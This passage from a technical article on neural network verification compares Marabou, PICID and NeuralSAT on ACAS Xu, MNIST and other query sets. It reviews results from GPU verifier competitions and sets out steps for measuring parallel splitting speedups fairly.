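The choice of queries also favored splitting. ACAS Xu networks suit input splitting, and each query had enough work to occupy many processors. If splitting had failed badly on a query, Marabou probably wouldn't have solved it within two hours on four cores, so the query would not have qualified. The results show that split-and-conquer can use a hundred workers effectively on suitable queries, but they provide no evidence about image networks.

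### PICID on 16 cores

More recently, Isac and colleagues tested PICID, the proof-producing verifier built on Marabou, with and without splitting, using 16 cores for the parallel runs. They also tested a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format.

Besides ACAS Xu, the evaluation also included three other sets of queries. Cersyve covers safety certificates for control systems, SafeNLP covers networks that classify sentences, and the MNIST set uses digit networks with 512 or 1,024 ReLUs, larger than those from 2020. The time limit per query was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST and 30 minutes for Cersyve and SafeNLP.

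| | ACAS Xu | Cersyve | SafeNLP | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of queries | 180 | 20 | 1,080 | 540 |
| solved without splitting, SAT / UNSAT | 42 / 95 | 10 / 8 | 620 / 246 | 25 / 209 |
| solved with splitting, SAT / UNSAT | 45 / 110 | 10 / 10 | 632 / 263 | 54 / 215 |
| shared UNSAT queries, Marabou | 522 s | 174 s | 94 s | 343 s |
| shared UNSAT queries, PICID without splitting | 226 s | 64 s | 19 s | 75 s |
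| shared UNSAT queries, PICID with splitting | 128 s | 30 s | 9 s | 50 s |

The times are averages over the queries that every tested method solved. Isac and colleagues report that PICID with splitting was 4 to 10.2 times as fast as Marabou on UNSAT queries. This speedup reflects both splitting and PICID's search method, which learns clauses from contradictions. Comparing each row of times with the next separates the two effects.

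| Speedup on shared UNSAT queries | ACAS Xu | Cersyve | SafeNLP | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from PICID's search method | 2.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| from splitting on 16 cores | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| both together | 4.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 6.8 |

The new search method helped more than using 16 cores did on all four sets. On ACAS Xu, splitting reduced the average time from 226 to 128 seconds. If all 16 cores were busy throughout, the parallel run used about 2,050 core-seconds, nine times the CPU time of the sequential run.

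Marabou could also solve these shared queries, so they exclude the hardest ones, where splitting helps more. On ACAS Xu, splitting solved 15 more UNSAT queries within the same limit. It helped more on SAT queries than on UNSAT queries. The average time for shared SAT queries fell from 241 to 59 seconds on ACAS Xu and from 845 to 150 seconds on MNIST, where splitting more than doubled the number of SAT queries solved.

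Splitting did less well on UNSAT queries for MNIST, where the average time over all solved queries rose from 367 to 520 seconds. Some increase is expected, because a method that solves more hard queries will have a higher average. But splitting solved only six more queries, which would add 32,400 seconds even at 90 minutes each, and the total time rose by about 35,100 seconds. Splitting must therefore have slowed down some of the harder queries or failed on some that PICID could solve without it.

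A user who needs a checked proof must also wait for the checking. On the shared ACAS Xu queries, splitting raised the average checking time from 114 seconds to 288. Verification and checking together took about 340 seconds without splitting and 416 with it, so the checked proof arrived later even though splitting gave the answer sooner. On the other three sets, splitting reduced the combined time.

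The checker ran out of time or memory on 11 of the 110 ACAS Xu proofs from the parallel runs and on none of the 95 from the sequential runs. Splitting therefore produced 15 more UNSAT answers but only four more fully valid proofs (98, up from 94).

Isac and colleagues also ran NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University that combines clause learning with fast approximate bounds. It solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, 45 SAT and 135 UNSAT. It averaged 49 seconds on the shared UNSAT queries, compared with 128 for PICID with splitting. But its checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic, validated only 58 of its proofs.

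PICID also solved fewer UNSAT queries (110) than Marabou did in 2020 with input splitting on eight cores (130), although PICID had twice as many cores and a longer time limit. The main reason is probably that PICID doesn't use symbolic bounds, which are difficult to turn into proofs. Marabou used them on ACAS Xu in 2020.

### Verifiers that use graphics processors

In competitions, NeuralSAT and most other leading verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs). They also split queries, but many keep the pieces inside one program and calculate bounds for a batch at once, instead of giving each piece to a separate solver.

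The competition rules let each team choose among machines that cost the same to rent. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each used a machine with a GPU and 32 virtual processors, while nnenum used one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. PyRAT, which also ran without a GPU, solved 185.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool named Vibecheck solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries on GPU machines. Ladner and colleagues list the time for each query. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the 45 queries for property 1, not counting a start-up time of about 7.5 seconds.

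Marabou entered neither competition, so these results can't be compared directly with split-and-conquer. They do show that ACAS Xu no longer separates the best verifiers, and that a GPU isn't essential for these networks, since nnenum and PyRAT did well without one.

SuperSimple, another 2026 entry, is a deliberately basic tool that never splits. It searches for a counterexample, calculates bounds on the output, and stops if neither settles the query. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries: 38 of the 47 SAT queries and 54 of the 139 UNSAT ones. About half of the standard test set can therefore be solved without splitting, and a better splitting rule can make little difference on those queries.

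For image networks, the share of queries SuperSimple solves depends on how the queries were chosen. On a set proposed by the developers of the CORA verifier, SuperSimple solved 147 of 180 queries and the best tools solved 152. The proposers of another set, which uses CIFAR-100 images, removed every query that a basic bound calculation could prove. On that set, SuperSimple proved no properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

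Two newer sets of queries provide more work for splitting. The first uses ReluSplitter, which makes queries harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer fixed ReLUs. The two best tools solved all 120 of these queries, while PyRAT solved 94. The second set uses image classifiers trained to be robust. Of its 60 queries, 18 had taken α,β-CROWN between 100 and 1,000 seconds in earlier tests, and another 18 had timed out after 1,000 seconds. The best tool solved 38.

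### Measuring a speedup fairly

A test of whether splitting helps should change only the splitting. The following steps avoid the problems described above:

1. Use the same base solver, with the same version and settings, with and without splitting. The two PICID configurations meet this condition, but PICID and Marabou do not.
2. Choose the queries before seeing any results, and include some that take the base solver at least several minutes. Report how many queries each method solved, and calculate speedups only on those that both solved.
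3. Report SAT and UNSAT queries separately, because a lucky partition can settle a SAT query almost immediately.
4. State the number of cores and workers, the memory per worker and the time limit. Repeat each run, because random choices and network delays affect the times.
5. Record both wall-clock time and CPU time, and label them. As the comparison of static and dynamic splitting showed, totals in different units can suggest a huge speedup that never happened. Include the time for preprocessing and partitioning, and for checking proofs if the user needs them.
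6. Give the same cores to a simpler method as well, such as running the whole query with a different random seed on each core. If there are many queries, also try solving one query per core.

The, conclusion can also depend on how the results are summarized. Suppose splitting reduces one query from 1,000 to 500 seconds and raises another from 10 to 40. The total falls from 1,010 to 540 seconds, a speedup of 1.9. But the geometric mean of the individual speedups, 2 and 0.25, is 0.7, which suggests that splitting makes the solver slower. The total matters to someone who has to solve both queries, while the geometric mean gives each query equal weight. Listing the time for every query lets readers calculate either.

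CPU time also helps to explain a disappointing speedup. For a run on p cores,

speedup = p × utilization / extra work.

Utilization is the CPU time of the parallel run divided by p times its wall-clock time, where p is the number of cores. Extra work is the CPU time of the parallel run divided by that of the sequential run. Suppose an UNSAT query takes 600 seconds on one core and 150 seconds on eight, a speedup of 4 out of a possible 8. The CPU time of the parallel run shows how much of the shortfall came from idle cores and how much from extra work.

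| CPU time on eight cores | Utilization | Extra work | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 s | 50% | 1 | a few long subqueries left other workers idle |
| 900 s | 75% | 1.5 | some idle time and some repeated work |
| 1,200 s | 100% | 2 | the splits did little to simplify the query |

Shorter budgets or more pieces per timeout should help in the first case. In the last case, they would probably create even more work, and a better splitting rule or fewer subqueries would be more useful. Adding cores is more likely to shorten the last run than the first, which already leaves half of the available time unused.
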